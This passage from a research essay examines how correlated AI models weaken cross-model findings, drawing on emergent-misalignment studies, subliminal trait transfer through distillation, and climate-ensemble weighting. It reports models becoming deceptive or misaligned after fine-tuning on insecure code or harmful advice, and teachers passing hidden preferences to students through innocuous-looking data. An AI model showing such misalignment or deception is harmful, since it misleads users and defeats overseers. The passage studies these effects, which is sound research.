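2. Train a matched control. For 12 of the 13 EMERGE datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers. Across all the controls, the average shift was −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the harmful versions, so the bad answers were responsible and not the extra training. Insecure code was the exception, because its control shared less than 5% of its prompts. Ministral shifted by 0.275 after training on this secure code, far more than in any other control run. Part of its apparent misalignment after insecure code may therefore come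 from training on code of any kind.

3. Check that the model can still do its job. A damaged model may give wrong answers that a judge mistakes for lies. Ministral had the largest shift in EMERGE and also lost the most capability, so its score may partly reflect damage. Capability loss does not explain the results in general, since Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much and had only a moderate shift. Researchers should also report how many answers they discard as incoherent. For Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 27 percentage points, which means that the before and after rates come from rather different sets of answers.

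4. Use several judges and compare them with people. The two EMERGE judges agreed closely with each other (0.80, where 1 is perfect). Their agreement with a human annotator was only about 0.6, on a sample that included many hard cases. For deception it was 0.44 and 0.36, although deception had the largest average shift of the eight behaviours. Judges can share a mistake, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it appears.

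5. Repeat the intervention with several seeds. EMERGE used one, and its narrow error margins reflect only the choice of test items. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B, at 0.220 and 0.197, might change places in a second run. Schreiber and Goldstein's two seeds were enough to expose the problem but too few to estimate how often a given model would show the effect.

6. Confirm that the intervention took hold. For insecure code, this means checking that the model now writes insecure code. A falling training error is not enough, as Qwen3.8-27B suggests. If models learn at different speeds, researchers can compare them at the same level of skill on the narrow task as well as after the same number of steps.

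Following these rules with three seeds and a control for every run would increase EMERGE's 104 fine-tuning runs to 624. A team that can't do that many runs could use fewer datasets, and repeat runs and add controls only for the models whose results would change the conclusion.

### What the evidence supports

The answer depends on the strength of the claim and on the training data.

| Claim | After insecure code | After a wider range of harmful data |
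|---|---|---|
| The effect can occur | Yes | Yes |
| It usually occurs | No, by the main measures used | Yes, among the open-weight models tested |
| It has a consistent direction | Probably | Yes, on average across datasets |
| It has a consistent size | No | No |
| It has the same internal cause | Behavioural tests cannot settle this | Behavioural tests cannot settle this |

There is no reasonable doubt that emergent misalignment can occur. Two teams found it in GPT-4o after training the model on insecure code, with secure code as a control, and others have found it in several families of open-weight models.

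For insecure code, "usually" is too strong. Only two of the 12 open-weight models showed a consistent effect, and even the more generous count of four is a minority. The claim is better supported for bad advice and other overtly harmful data. All 12 models became misaligned after training on the medical data, and seven of EMERGE's eight had an average shift of at least 0.079. But neither set of models is a random sample, and Domingues and colleagues deliberately chose the most overt version of each dataset, so subtler data might have weaker effects.

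The direction is fairly consistent. With one seed, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct became slightly but significantly more aligned after training on insecure code. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among 23 such comparisons, though, and with the other seed the model became less aligned. GPT-OSS-20B also became more aligned, with both seeds, but neither result was significant. In EMERGE, no model's average shift was below zero.

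Nobody can yet predict how large the effect will be in a new model. The average shift ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 under a single recipe. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the same eight questions about 20% of the time in one study and 7.5% of the time in another.

Researchers don't yet know whether larger models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment, which matters because the models people most want to know about are large. They would need to fine-tune several sizes of model from one family, some above 200 billion parameters, on the same data with several seeds, and check that each model had learned the narrow task. They would also need permission to fine-tune the newest closed models. Among closed models, Schreiber and Goldstein could fine-tune only GPT-4o, because Anthropic and Google offered no suitable service. OpenAI's service did not let them inspect the model partway through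 training.

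## Why AI models resemble one another

Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open-weight models included both DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version. These two provide less evidence than two unrelated models would, since their common pretraining may have made both susceptible to emergent misalignment. Models from different developers also have common causes for their behavior, though these are harder to see. If a finding results from a common cause that the target system lacks, agreement among the models is misleading.

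| What the models share | How it makes them alike | A finding it could make look general |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Developers collect many of the same public pages | Models believe a certain falsehood |
| Text written by other AI models | One assistant's answers end up in the next models' training data | Models refuse requests in the same words |
| Distillation | A developer trains one model on another's outputs | Models of every size reason in a certain style |
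| Base weights | Several teams fine-tune one pretrained model | A training method improves models |
| Merging | Someone combines the weights of several models into one | Models have a trait that came from one popular parent |
| Architecture and optimiser | Most developers train transformers with similar rules for adjusting the weights | Models overlook facts in the middle of a long document |
| Benchmarks | Developers keep the changes that raise the same scores | Models guess when they don't know |
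| Post-training | Developers reward similar answers | Models back down when users object |
| Staff and papers | Recipes travel between companies | Models have a side effect of a fashionable technique |

Researchers have measured the effects of distillation and shared weights in experiments. It is clear how most of the other causes make models alike, but it is hard to say how much, because developers publish so little about their data and methods.

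### Text that passes from model to model

If a widely copied web page contains an error about a drug, models from five companies may repeat it, while a model that learned medicine mainly from licensed textbooks might not. Filtering can also increase the overlap between companies' training data, because many developers judge quality by similar standards.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models now write training data, filter pretraining text, label preferences and judge outputs, jobs that people or hand-written rules used to do. If several developers use the same model for these jobs, all their assistants can pick up its preferences. A preference for long answers, for instance, might look like a general property of assistants when it came from the one model that judged their outputs.

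Distillation makes models resemble one another more directly, by training a student model to imitate a teacher. The student learns either from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Developers often use distillation to make a small model from a large one, which complicates tests across model sizes. If a company distilled its three smaller models from its largest, a behaviour that appears at all four sizes may have arisen only once.

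A student model can even pick up traits that are never mentioned in its training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats, for example, and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything else. The student trains on the remaining numbers without the instruction, and afterwards often names the cat as its favourite animal.

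The usual explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. In a student that started with the same weights, the adjustments that reproduce those numbers also tend to produce the love of cats. A student that started with different weights would need different adjustments to reproduce the numbers, and these need not produce the love of cats.

Most experiments fit this explanation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass three animal preferences between an OLMo model and a Qwen model and found no transfer in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same pattern for a skill. A Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary requests. A student with the same base, trained on those answers, improved its accuracy at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. A Nemotron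 student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the factors that make up a "same base". They used small Pythia and OLMo models and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
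|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. Every row shows some transfer, so a shared base isn't strictly necessary, but the effect was usually tiny without one. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after training so long that the student got worse at ordinary text.

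When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, the base model mattered much less. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in the closest comparisons, pairs using the same model had no consistent advantage. This is partly because the probabilities included those for animal names, even though the text never mentioned animals. This kind of distillation requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a compatible way of dividing text into tokens, so it is most likely to happen within one company or with an open-weight teacher.

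Subliminal learning also depends on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA adapters, mainly medium-sized ones, and concluded that it was an artefact of the method. Feng and colleagues then tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that the smallest adapter transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. With far more data, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference for cats.

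The test setting also matters. One of Nief and colleagues' Qwen students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) as in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

Two models trained on the outputs of the same teacher model may share a preference that neither a person nor a filter can find in those outputs. Searching the training data for suspicious patterns is therefore not enough for a cross-model study. The researcher also needs to know which models were trained on which others' outputs.

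### Shared weights and family trees

Fine-tuned copies of one base model are the clearest case of dependence between models. Merged models are harder to classify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, notes that a model family forms a simple tree only if it contains no merged models, because a merged model has more than one parent.

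*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a similar collection with 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) reports that the site held 2.56 million models by February 2026. Many records did not fully document the base model, so the study had to combine several fields from each record. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found that over 60% of models on an earlier, smaller version of the site had no information about their heritage.

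Horwitz and colleagues reconstructed models' family trees from their weights alone. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only a little, so the distance between two models' weights indicates how many steps separate them in the tree. In a test tree of 21 models, the correlation between weight distance and number of steps was 0.99. To tell parent from child, they counted unusually large or small weights, which become more common during pretraining and rarer during fine-tuning. They then used an algorithm to search for the tree that best fitted both kinds of evidence.

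This requires downloadable weights, so other teams work from outputs. *PhyloLM* (2024) compares the tokens that models generate, much as geneticists compare genes. It recovered the known tree of five models descended from Mistral 7B, though with different prompts it put the root in the wrong place. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, gave 600 questions to 305 models from 153 organisations, turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far apart the models were. The resulting tree included undocumented relationships. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the fact that a fine-tuned model gives unusually high probability to the examples it was trained on, as do models descended from it.

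Comparing weights misses distillation, because a student can have a different architecture from its teacher and separate weights. Comparing outputs can detect distillation, but it may also group models that answer alike for some other reason. It becomes circular if the outputs include the behaviour under study, because every agreement would then count as evidence that the models are related. A researcher who wants to know whether models flatter users should infer how the models are related from other outputs, such as their answers to trivia questions.

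Records can also be wrong in controlled experiments. The PolyPythias collection includes models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights. Tang and colleagues discovered that the starting weights were the same, and retrained two of the models to get a real comparison. Tests on the original models therefore could not show that a finding survives a change of starting weights.

### Common recipes and goals

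Developers use many of the same methods even when they don't copy each other's models, and family trees don't show this. Nearly all large language models use attention, and most developers train them with a variant of the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. A weakness caused by attention will appear across models that use it, whatever data they were trained on, and could disappear if developers change the design.

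Shared benchmarks make models alike through selection. Each company tries many changes to its training recipe and keeps those that raise its scores, so rivals that use the same tests end up with models that share whatever traits score well. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", for example, every company that optimises for it will favour models that guess. A researcher might then conclude that language models can't recognise their own ignorance, when the cause was a scoring rule that the industry could change in a year.

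Post-training also makes models more alike, since companies want similar assistants and may buy ratings from the same contractors. Published methods spread quickly, and employees who change jobs take unpublished practices with them. These connections are the hardest to trace because they leave no shared file or set of weights to look for.

Some evidence suggests that models from different developers also resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Models agreed more if they had the same developer or base architecture, but also if both were accurate. Shared data and benchmarks could explain the agreement between accurate models, but so could the questions themselves, because some wrong answers are nearly right and better models are more likely to choose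 them.

### Climate models under different names

Climate scientists have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Their main archive, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), collects simulations from any modelling centre that follows its rules, which makes it a convenience ensemble. Building a climate model takes years, so a centre may take its ocean or atmosphere component from another centre, or run an existing model with a few changes under a new name. In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2018) warn that whether agreement among models is a sign of robustness depends on how independent the models are.

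Kuma et al. (2023), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, used the published literature to trace the code of 167 climate models and identified 12 main families. In a summary, the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) counts 14 families and reports that the three largest made up about 52% of the archive's fifth round (CMIP5) and about 70% of its sixth (CMIP6).

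Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS v1.0.1)*, grouped climate models into families by their output. They compared maps of average temperature and air pressure for 1905 to 2005, leaving out regions where the models hardly differed or where chance variation was large. Models formed a family if they were closer to one another than to any other model and within a set distance of one another. The 37 models in their CMIP6 sample formed only 19 groups. The 29 in CMIP5 had formed 20, so the newer, larger sample contained no more independent models.

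Models' names and institutions did not reliably show which models were alike. Five models from Britain, South Korea and Australia formed one family because they used the same atmosphere component. Models from two French centres also formed a family, although they did not share an atmosphere component, perhaps because the centres had begun to collaborate or the models used similar ocean components. Japan's MIROC6 and MIROC-ES2L came from the same developers but differed more than most pairs of unrelated models.

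These families affected estimates of climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The CMIP6 values had two peaks, and copies of high-sensitivity models had made the upper peak larger. Merrifield and colleagues counted each family only once by drawing one member from each at random, and they repeated this 10,000 times. The median sensitivity fell by 0.43 °C, to 3.44 °C. In CMIP5 the same procedure lowered it by only 0.11 °C, because the copies were spread more evenly.

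Kuma et al. kept every model but gave less weight to those with many relatives. Family weighting gives each family the same total weight, split equally among its members. Ancestry weighting divides the total at each branch of the tree, so a model that split off early gets more weight than one on a later branch with many models. Both methods lowered the average climate sensitivity in CMIP6 by about 0.25 °C.

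Models with shared ancestry don't always behave alike, however. Stanley (2023), in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*, reports that members of a family tend to give similar estimates, as did six models descended from one British atmosphere model. But climate sensitivity varied widely within CMIP6's two largest families, which have 17 and 14 models, partly because centres adjust borrowed components to fit the rest of their model. Shared ancestry is a reason to check whether models repeat one another's results, but the check may find little repetition.

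### Weighting by independence and performance

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections*, combined a penalty for resembling other models with a reward for matching observations. The weight of model i is

w_i = e^(−(D_i/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ_(j≠i) e^(−(S_ij/σ_S)²))

D_i is model i's distance from the observed climate, and S_ij is its distance from another model, j. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how small a distance counts as close. The numerator shrinks as the model gets further from observations. The denominator is 1 for a model unlike any other. An exact copy has distance 0 and adds e^0 = 1 to the denominator, so each of two identical models gets half the weight it would get alone.

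To test how the weighting handles similar models, Brunner and colleagues took one run of a model and added it to the ensemble as if it were a new model. Adding a run of MIROC6, which has no close relatives, cut MIROC6's weight by almost half and left the other models' weights unchanged. When they added a run of a German model from a large family, that model's weight fell by about 20% and several of its relatives also lost weight.

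With the full formula, projected warming by 2081–2100 under the highest-emissions scenario fell from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C, relative to the 1995–2014 average. Most of this drop came from the top line of the formula, because several models that projected strong future warming had matched the recent past badly. The three worst performers received less than a twentieth of the weight they would have had under equal weighting.

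The team also tested whether the weights reliably improved a forecast. They treated each of 27 older models in turn as if it were the real planet, weighted the newer models by how well they matched its simulated past, and compared the weighted forecast with its simulated future. The weights made the forecast worse in about 15% of cases.

Family weighting is easy to apply to AI models. The eight models in Domingues and colleagues' EMERGE benchmark included three Qwen models, three Gemma models, one Llama and one Ministral. Their average misalignment shift after harmful fine-tuning was 0.23. Giving each family equal weight raises the average to 0.30, because Llama and Ministral, which had the two largest shifts, now count for a quarter each instead of an eighth. The same correction lowered climate projections, so dependence among models does not always exaggerate an effect.

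### No observed climate for AI models

The numerator of Brunner and colleagues' formula has no counterpart here, because AI models do not all represent one system that researchers could observe. A researcher who wants to give Ministral's large shift less weight needs another reason, such as the damage fine-tuning did to its capability or evidence that the model is unlike the target system.

General ability in AI models is not a good substitute for accuracy about the climate in climate models. Benchmarks measure general ability, and many questions have right answers, but being good at mathematics does not make a model a better guide to how often assistants flatter people. Accurate models also tend to make the same mistakes, so giving them more weight could favour the models that resemble one another most, whereas the independence weights are meant to do the opposite.

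Without a common target, it is also harder to tell copying from legitimate agreement. Early versions of the climate method judged performance and independence by the same measurements. Merrifield and colleagues describe the worry that as models improved, they would all come closer to the real climate and therefore to one another, and the method would penalise them for being accurate. Climate scientists solved this by using separate measurements for the two purposes. AI researchers can do something similar when a question has a correct answer, by looking only at errors. But there is no correct rate at which an assistant should back down, so if five models all do it 30% of the time, we can't tell from that figure whether they arrived at it separately.

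That leaves weighting models by independence alone, which depends on how researchers define a family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from its own R1 model, so its way of reasoning comes largely from DeepSeek. It should probably count as one with other Llama models when the finding is about internal mechanisms, and with R1 when the finding is about reasoning style. If the result changes with the grouping, the study should report both versions.

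## Counting how many independent models there are

Sorting models into families tells a researcher which ones may repeat one another's results, but not how much information the whole set carries. The effective number of models puts a figure on this. It is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the correlated models in the ensemble. The usual formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling:

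n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models, r is the average correlation between two models' results, and n_eff is the effective number of independent models. n_eff equals k when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1.

To derive Kish's formula, suppose each model's result has variance v. The average of n independent results has variance v/n. If every pair of results has correlation r, the average of k of them has the larger variance (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)r). Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

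For nine models with r = 0.391, n_eff is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models would raise it only slightly. Dividing the formula's numerator and denominator by k gives 1 / (r + (1 − r)/k), which approaches 1/r as k grows, so n_eff can never exceed about 2.6 at this value of r.

| Average correlation | 5 models | 9 models | 32 models | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
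| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The ceiling rests on the assumption that each new model is as correlated with the existing models as they are with one another. Adding a different kind of model can raise the ceiling.

### When some models are more alike than others

An average correlation can hide a group of near-copies. Researchers can instead calculate the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of models. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the models' variation follows one common pattern, and the eigenvalues add up to k, the number of models. If the models are independent, all k eigenvalues are 1, while if they are exact copies, one eigenvalue is k and the rest are 0.

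Two common methods turn the eigenvalues into an effective number of models. The first divides k by the largest eigenvalue, which matches Kish's formula when all the correlations are equal. The second, the participation ratio, divides the square of the eigenvalues' sum by the sum of their squares, and usually gives a higher number. For nine models whose pairwise correlations are all 0.391, the first gives 2.2 and the second about 4, so a study should state which it used.

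Suppose an ensemble has three identical models and three that are unrelated to each other or to the identical ones. The eigenvalues are 3, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The largest-eigenvalue method gives 2, while the participation ratio and Kish's formula both give 3. The ensemble contains four different models, but these methods give a lower count because they keep all three copies at full weight. A researcher who dropped two of the copies would have four independent results.

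### Wrong answers in common

Most measurements of correlation between language models come from tests with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses one set of 349 models tested on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and another of 71 models tested on 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger set of models and 60% in the smaller. Random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

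Among the 71 models, two from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, since two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. Among the 349 models, a shared company added 7 points, a shared architecture added 8, and the same difference in accuracy added only 5. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

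Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities they assign to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For instance, two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they agree on 85%, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

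Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Common ownership can't explain this trend, and Goel and colleagues did not establish its cause.

Both studies' baselines treat all the wrong answers to a question as equally likely, which they rarely are. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a stricter baseline that preserved how often each model gave each answer, so a shared preference for option B would not count as excess agreement. In an exploratory check, two smaller Claude models still shared more wrong answers with GPT models than this baseline predicted. But the check can't rule out that the same wrong answer to a question looked plausible to every model.

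### Panels of AI judges

Researchers often have several AI judges mark the same answers and trust the marks on which they agree. Kohli (2026) tested how much evidence this agreement provides in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, a judge had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from their most common label.

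The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives the effective number of 2.2 calculated above. All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, with the same error rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 pairs and probably wrong on none. When the nine gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9% of the time, but with independent errors it would have been correct 99.99% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, hardly better than the best single judge's 71.8%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation and lowered the effective number to 1.9.

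Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. The ten judges were five open-weight models with two prompts each, and they chose the better answer in each of 1,133 pairs. On a set of 400 pairs, the five models were equivalent to 2.8 independent judges with one prompt each and 3.8 with both, so the second prompt doubled the number of votes but added the equivalent of only about one independent judge.

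The more accurate judges made more similar errors. On those 400 pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A set of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9. Adding the five weaker open-weight models doubled this to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But a majority vote of the first three models alone was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. A higher effective number doesn't guarantee a more accurate panel, because it measures only how little the judges repeat one another.

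Ignoring the correlation can change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs from one category of the test and checked whether the judges preferred one set of answers to the other. A statistical test that treated every vote as independent found a significant preference in 79% of samples, while one that treated each pair as a single observation found it in 52%.

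The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, calculated it in three ways from the same answers by 32 judges. The judges' tasks were Kohli's main task (MNLI), a similar one (SNLI), and AlphaNLI, in which the judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations.

| What the calculation measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
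|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against a single correct label | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| How well the panel estimates the spread of people's labels | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| How varied the judges' departures from people's labels are | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The last two rows are in units of people. For example, the MNLI panel estimated the spread of opinion about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people would have. Li and colleagues project that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise this to only 2.4. The bottom row is higher because judges can make different errors without their average getting closer to what people think.

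AI judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that a model received higher marks the more its mistakes resembled the judge's. An apparent difference between model families in a cross-model study could therefore come from the judge. One of the two EMERGE judges was a Llama model, like one of the models tested, but the judges' identical rankings suggest that this did little harm.

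### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Errors can be correlated even when models have nothing in common. Suppose half the questions are easy, with each model wrong 10% of the time, and half are hard, with each wrong 50% of the time. On any given question, the models err independently. But their errors cluster on the hard questions, so across the whole test they have a correlation of 0.19. Nine such models would have an effective number of 3.6.

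In Kohli's data, sentence pairs that divide people explain only a small part of the correlation between models, which was 0.39. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from those that people had given each pair. The simulated people answered independently, yet a panel of ten was equivalent to only 5.8 independent people, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. However, some pairs may be hard for models for reasons that don't affect people, and this comparison would miss them.

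Faulty answer keys have a similar effect, because the test marks every model that gives the true answer as wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions, all models lose the mark on those, and they err independently on 10% of the rest. Their apparent errors then have a correlation of 0.31. If the models err on only 2% of the rest, the correlation rises to 0.71, because most of their apparent errors now come from the key. Faulty keys could therefore account for some of the rise in correlation among more accurate models.

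Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Such questions were rare in a test of over 12,000. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which 15 small models estimated quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of their labels at random, which raised the correlation for the open-weight judges only from 0.21 to 0.23. Those judges were already wrong more than a third of the time, so the same check would be more informative for the leading models, which made few errors.

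Someone who wants to know whether the models learned the same mistakes should remove these effects first, but someone who relies on a panel's majority vote should leave them in, because errors the judges share make the vote fail whatever caused them.

### Correlated answers and correlated traits

All these figures measure whether models err on the same items when they answer or judge, not whether a finding about the models, such as susceptibility to harmful fine-tuning, holds across them because they share ancestry. We therefore can't conclude from Kohli's result that nine models in a study of emergent misalignment count as 2.2 independent models.

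A researcher can correlate two models' answers by comparing them across hundreds of questions. But a trait such as susceptibility has only one value for each model, and two values are not enough to calculate a correlation. The researcher has to look at many models and check whether related models have more similar values than unrelated ones.

| | Correlated answers | Correlated traits |
|---|---|---|
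| Question | Do the models go wrong on the same items? | Do related models have similar values of the trait? |
| Data | Many answers from each model | One value for each model, and its family |
| Use | Deciding how far to trust a panel's vote | Deciding how many separate cases of a finding there are |

Either kind of correlation can occur without the other. Two models may repeat the same false facts because they were trained on the same web pages, yet respond differently to harmful fine-tuning because their developers post-trained them differently. Two others may answer different factual questions correctly but abandon their answers equally often when users object, because their developers used the same post-training recipe.

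A model's family also seems to matter less for its answers than for some of its traits. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between the two kinds of pair. By contrast, Al Hasan and Biswas found that the tendency to refuse requests varied less within families than between them. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports a similar pattern in how 23 models responded to different goals.

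### Estimating the effective number for a trait

The first step is to split the variation in the trait into differences between families and differences within them:

ρ = variance between families / (variance between families + variance within families)

This is the intraclass correlation, which estimates how strongly two models from one family resemble each other in the trait. If models from different families are independent, the effective number is

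n_eff = k / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the family size averaged over models, which equals the sum of the squared family sizes divided by k. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) applies the same method to questions rather than models. Its industrial maintenance test has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.9, so each group of 45 provides little more information than one question.

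Of the eight EMERGE models, for example, three are Qwen, three are Gemma, one is Llama and one is Ministral, so m is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/8, or 2.5. The trait is the average shift towards misalignment after harmful fine-tuning. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the shifts have a variance of about 0.011. The variance between families is about 0.021, after subtracting the variance in family averages that variation within families would produce. This makes ρ about 0.65, so the eight models count as 8 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.65), or about four, independent models.

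That figure is very uncertain. Ministral had by far the largest shift, and without it the estimated variance between families falls to zero, so the other seven models would count as seven independent ones. An approximate 95% interval for ρ in the full ensemble runs from 0 to 0.97, so the effective number could be from 3.3 to 8.

Four families are too few to estimate reliably how much families differ, and only two of them have more than one member, so only those two can show how much models differ within a family. Testing each model on thousands more questions wouldn't help. Al Hasan and Biswas had the same problem, and the family differences in two measures of refusal and compliance were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.14).

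An estimate of zero variance between model families is equally weak evidence when it rests on a few models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a study of signals inside language models, found no such variance across seven models. But 9% of the variation came from different prompt formats suiting different families, so a study using only one format could have mistaken this for a general difference between families.

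Noise makes models look more independent than they are. If a model's result would change with a new random seed, that variation counts as a difference within families and lowers ρ. EMERGE used one seed per model, so its models may resemble others in the same family more than the estimate suggests. Repeated runs would let researchers measure the noise and subtract it.

Adding new families is usually better than adding members to the families already tested. If ρ is 0.65, twelve models from three families of four count as about 4.1 independent models, while twelve from six families of two count as about 7.3. The second ensemble also gives a better estimate of ρ, because it has more families to compare and still has two members in each. When there are too few families to estimate ρ usefully, a study can report the effective number of models for several plausible values. For the EMERGE models,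 the effective number would be 5.8 if ρ were 0.25 and 3.8 if ρ were 0.75.

### A different number for each finding

A set of models can provide more independent information about one trait than about another. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked 15 models from six families to rate moral statements while playing each of 100 characters. They measured how consistent a model's ratings were when it answered repeatedly as the same character, and how much its ratings changed between characters.

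Model family explained 96% of the variation in consistency, with the Claude models far more consistent than the rest. It explained 54% of the variation in how much the ratings changed between characters, but this result was not statistically significant, and sorting 15 models into six such groups at random would explain 36% on average. The two percentages imply a ρ of about 0.95 and 0.32. By the formula above, the 15 models are equivalent to about five independent ones for consistency and about nine for the change between characters.

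Other studies also find that how much model family matters depends on the outcome. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models under six conditions. Family accounted for 9% of the variation in accuracy, 8% in high-risk errors and 17% in dangerous overconfidence. A study that measures several behaviours therefore needs to estimate the effective number of independent models separately for each.

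Models can also be alike for reasons other than family. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models harmful instructions in a simulated hospital room. Among the open-weight models, how often they complied depended mainly on size and release date, and family explained almost nothing once the analysis accounted for both. For this behaviour, two models of similar size and date from different companies may be less independent of each other than a large and a small model from one company.

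The method also misses any cause that all the families share. If every developer used the same training step and it gave their models the same trait, the families would hardly differ, so the estimate of ρ would be near zero and the formula would count every model as independent. This may have happened with the change in moral ratings between characters, which varied little across the 15 models. Costa and colleagues suggest that the change comes mainly from pretraining, which uses much the same text across developers, although they did not test this by training models on different text. If they are right, the nine effective models all got the trait from one common source.

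## Pooling results from many models

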